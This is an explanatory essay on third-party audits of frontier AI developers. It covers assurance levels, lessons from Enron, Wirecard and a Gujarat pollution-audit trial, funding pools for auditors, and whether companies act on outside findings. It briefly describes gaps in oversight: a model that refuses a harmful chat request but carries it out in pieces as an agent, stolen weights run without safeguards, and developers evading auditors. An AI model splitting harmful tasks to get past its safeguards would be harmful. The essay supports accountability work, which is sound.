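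The accord's signatories promised an assessment of whether their controls are "working", which might mean that staff operate them as designed or that the controls prevent harm. Cooley also reads Illinois's law broadly, and expects auditors to examine whether safeguards are effective. To do this, auditors would need criteria that neither the accord nor the law provides.

### Four levels of assurance

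Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. Brundage works at AVERI, and the co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and several universities.

They argue that auditors should judge a company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They give four examples:

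- The auditor examines the best-known product, while a riskier model runs inside the company, such as the research model in July's attack on Hugging Face.
- The weights stay the same, but the company changes the instructions, filters or tools around them after the audit.
- Each component is safe alone but not in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may carry it out in pieces as an agent.
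- The public service is secure, but the computers that store the weights are not. Someone who steals the weights can run the model with none of the safeguards.

Each level rules out more of these errors than the one below it:

| Level | Evidence and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of queries to several versions of one system, plus selected documents and interviews | Most of the company's statements about itself | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
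| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access to all models, with training data and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
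| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Very little, apart from unknown methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model being audited is the one customers use. An AAL-3 auditor would also track the company's computing power, so that the company could not hide a large training run. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the auditor must assume that the company is trying to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

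Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, and they assumed heavy investment when they gave dates for both. METR's pilot with four companies had some features of AAL-2 but covered only a month.

The levels describe the strength of the evidence, so an AAL-3 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer had followed a framework with lenient thresholds. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by asking auditors to judge companies against regulations and the best industry practice as well as the companies' own policies, and to choose some of the measures themselves. Even at AAL-4, hardware logs would record which training runs took place but not what the model learned.

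### Enron, Wirecard and the inspection of auditors

These audits depend on auditors being willing to report bad news about a paying client. The Transparency Coalition argues that accounting firms stake their reputation on each audit opinion, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron.

Enron is an awkward example for this argument, because the risk of ruin did not keep Andersen honest. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. In 2000 it had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The Andersen partners who handled Enron had a large, immediate reason to keep it happy, while the damage to the firm's reputation was uncertain and would fall on thousands of colleagues.

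Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and required audit firms to change the partner in charge every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the biggest audit firms every year and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, but each company still pays its own auditor.

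An auditor can fail in a simpler way, by not confirming evidence at its source. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. For several of those years, it accepted documents from a trustee as evidence of money supposedly held in bank accounts in Asia, instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that the money, €1.9 billion, probably did not exist. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on certain new audit clients for two years.

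EY might have found the missing money by writing to the right bank, whereas a rule about consulting fees would not have revealed it. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's summary of its test results is in a similar position. At AAL-1, auditors openly rely on such summaries, which is better than doing so unnoticed, but readers of the audit have to remember that the auditors relied on them.

### The experiment in Gujarat

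A two-year trial in Gujarat by Duflo and colleagues, discussed earlier in connection with certificates, tested what happens when the client no longer picks the auditor. State rules already required the industrial plants in the trial to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the environmental regulator.

The researchers left about half of the plants under the usual system and changed four things for the others:

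- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Many plants had been paying less than that.
- Other engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

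Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. False passes were much rarer in the reformed group. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly in the reformed one, which suggests that the problem was mostly their incentives rather than their skill or character.

Pollution at the plants in the reformed group also fell, by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters accounted for much of the fall. The plants presumably expected the regulator to act on an honest report. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

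Because the researchers made the changes together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. A reformer who copied the central pool but skipped the repeat measurements might get a smaller effect. The trial also took place in one state, with auditors whose task was to read a physical quantity off an instrument.

### A common pool for AI auditors

Under both the Illinois law and, apparently, the White House accord, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois law forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans fees that depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please the developer. The law does not explicitly stop an auditor from also selling the developer advice, and it does not appoint anyone to inspect the auditor's work.

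Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for favourable ones, and wait before moving between an AI company and an audit role. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

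A pool like Gujarat's would be cheap by the industry's standards. If six developers each needed an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, and a second team repeated a fifth of the work, the total would be about $7.2 million a year, or $1.2 million each. The Act already lets Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering it, and the state could collect the money the same way if lawmakers extended that charge to the audits.

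Repeat measurements would work for some parts of an AI audit. The developer could keep a copy of the exact model the first team tested, and the second team could run some of the same tests on it. If the first team had reported a 17% success rate at break-ins and the second found 40%, someone would have to explain the difference. A judgement about whether the company's safety culture is sound is much harder to repeat.

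A more practical obstacle to random assignment is the shortage of auditors. If only four organisations in the country can do the work, and a developer has recently employed or paid three of them, only one is left and the choice cannot be random. Developers would also object to showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen. A compromise might let each developer reject one or two names from an accredited list before the draw.

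Government testers would avoid the payment problem, but they can face other pressures. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. An administration that wants a model released, or is quarrelling with its developer, could influence a public tester as effectively as a fee influences a private one.

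### Objections to compulsory audits

Some people doubt that compulsory audits can work yet because there are too few auditors. The few people who understand both frontier models and audit evidence can earn more at AI companies than at audit firms. Desai notes that technical evaluators know how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Mixed teams, in which a lead auditor hires specialists, would help. MultiState points out that the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise, and a guaranteed market should attract some of them. The companies that signed the accord did not allow any time for this.

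Auditors also lack agreed criteria for judging whether a developer is safe. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how to conduct an audit but not how much help with a virus is too much. Experience with online platforms suggests that auditors will start anyway and improvise. This causes problems, as Brown found, but it also produces published examples that regulators can compare and turn into rules. Auditors might sensibly begin with claims that evidence can settle, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, and leave broader opinions until there are criteria for them.

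Audits can also create false comfort. A headline that a developer "passed" its audit may reassure people who don't know that the auditor read documents and never ran the model. That reassurance may even let the company take more risks than it would have without the audit. Clear reporting reduces this danger, and Illinois requires the auditor to describe the methods and the information reviewed. But most people will see only the headline, so the wording of the opinion matters a great deal, and "complied with its own framework" is much harder to misunderstand than "passed".

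Companies may also respond to an audit by writing less down. The law firm Cooley warns clients that regulators could use an audit report as a roadmap, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but auditors may see less of developers' frankest safety discussions if those discussions go through lawyers. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat a refusal of access without a good reason as evidence against the company, as financial auditors can.

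Yearly audits struggle to keep up with AI developers, which may release about three major models between one audit and the next. Findings about how the company makes decisions stay valid for longer, which is a point in favour of the Illinois approach. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, checking again after each release or serious incident, and automatically monitoring whatever changes daily. They would also have each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Desai mentions a certification for AI agents that already includes quarterly tests, which would cover each model at least once at that rate of release.

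### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Audits are of limited use if companies ignore them. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper and three colleagues at Harvard looked for evidence of this. They collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 described problems with a particular model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

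The group judged that 179 of the findings involved a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

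The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a developer might fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found it. It might have good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a repair can show attackers where the weakness was. The study shows that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company acted, which is a problem in itself. Most of these evaluators also had no formal right to an answer, unlike the auditor of a large platform.

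Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in food safety, transport and finance. The Illinois law is weaker than the European one on this point because developers do not have to reply to the auditor's recommendations for improvement. The state could require a written plan within a month, as the EU does for platforms, and ask the next year's auditor to check whether the developer had carried it out.
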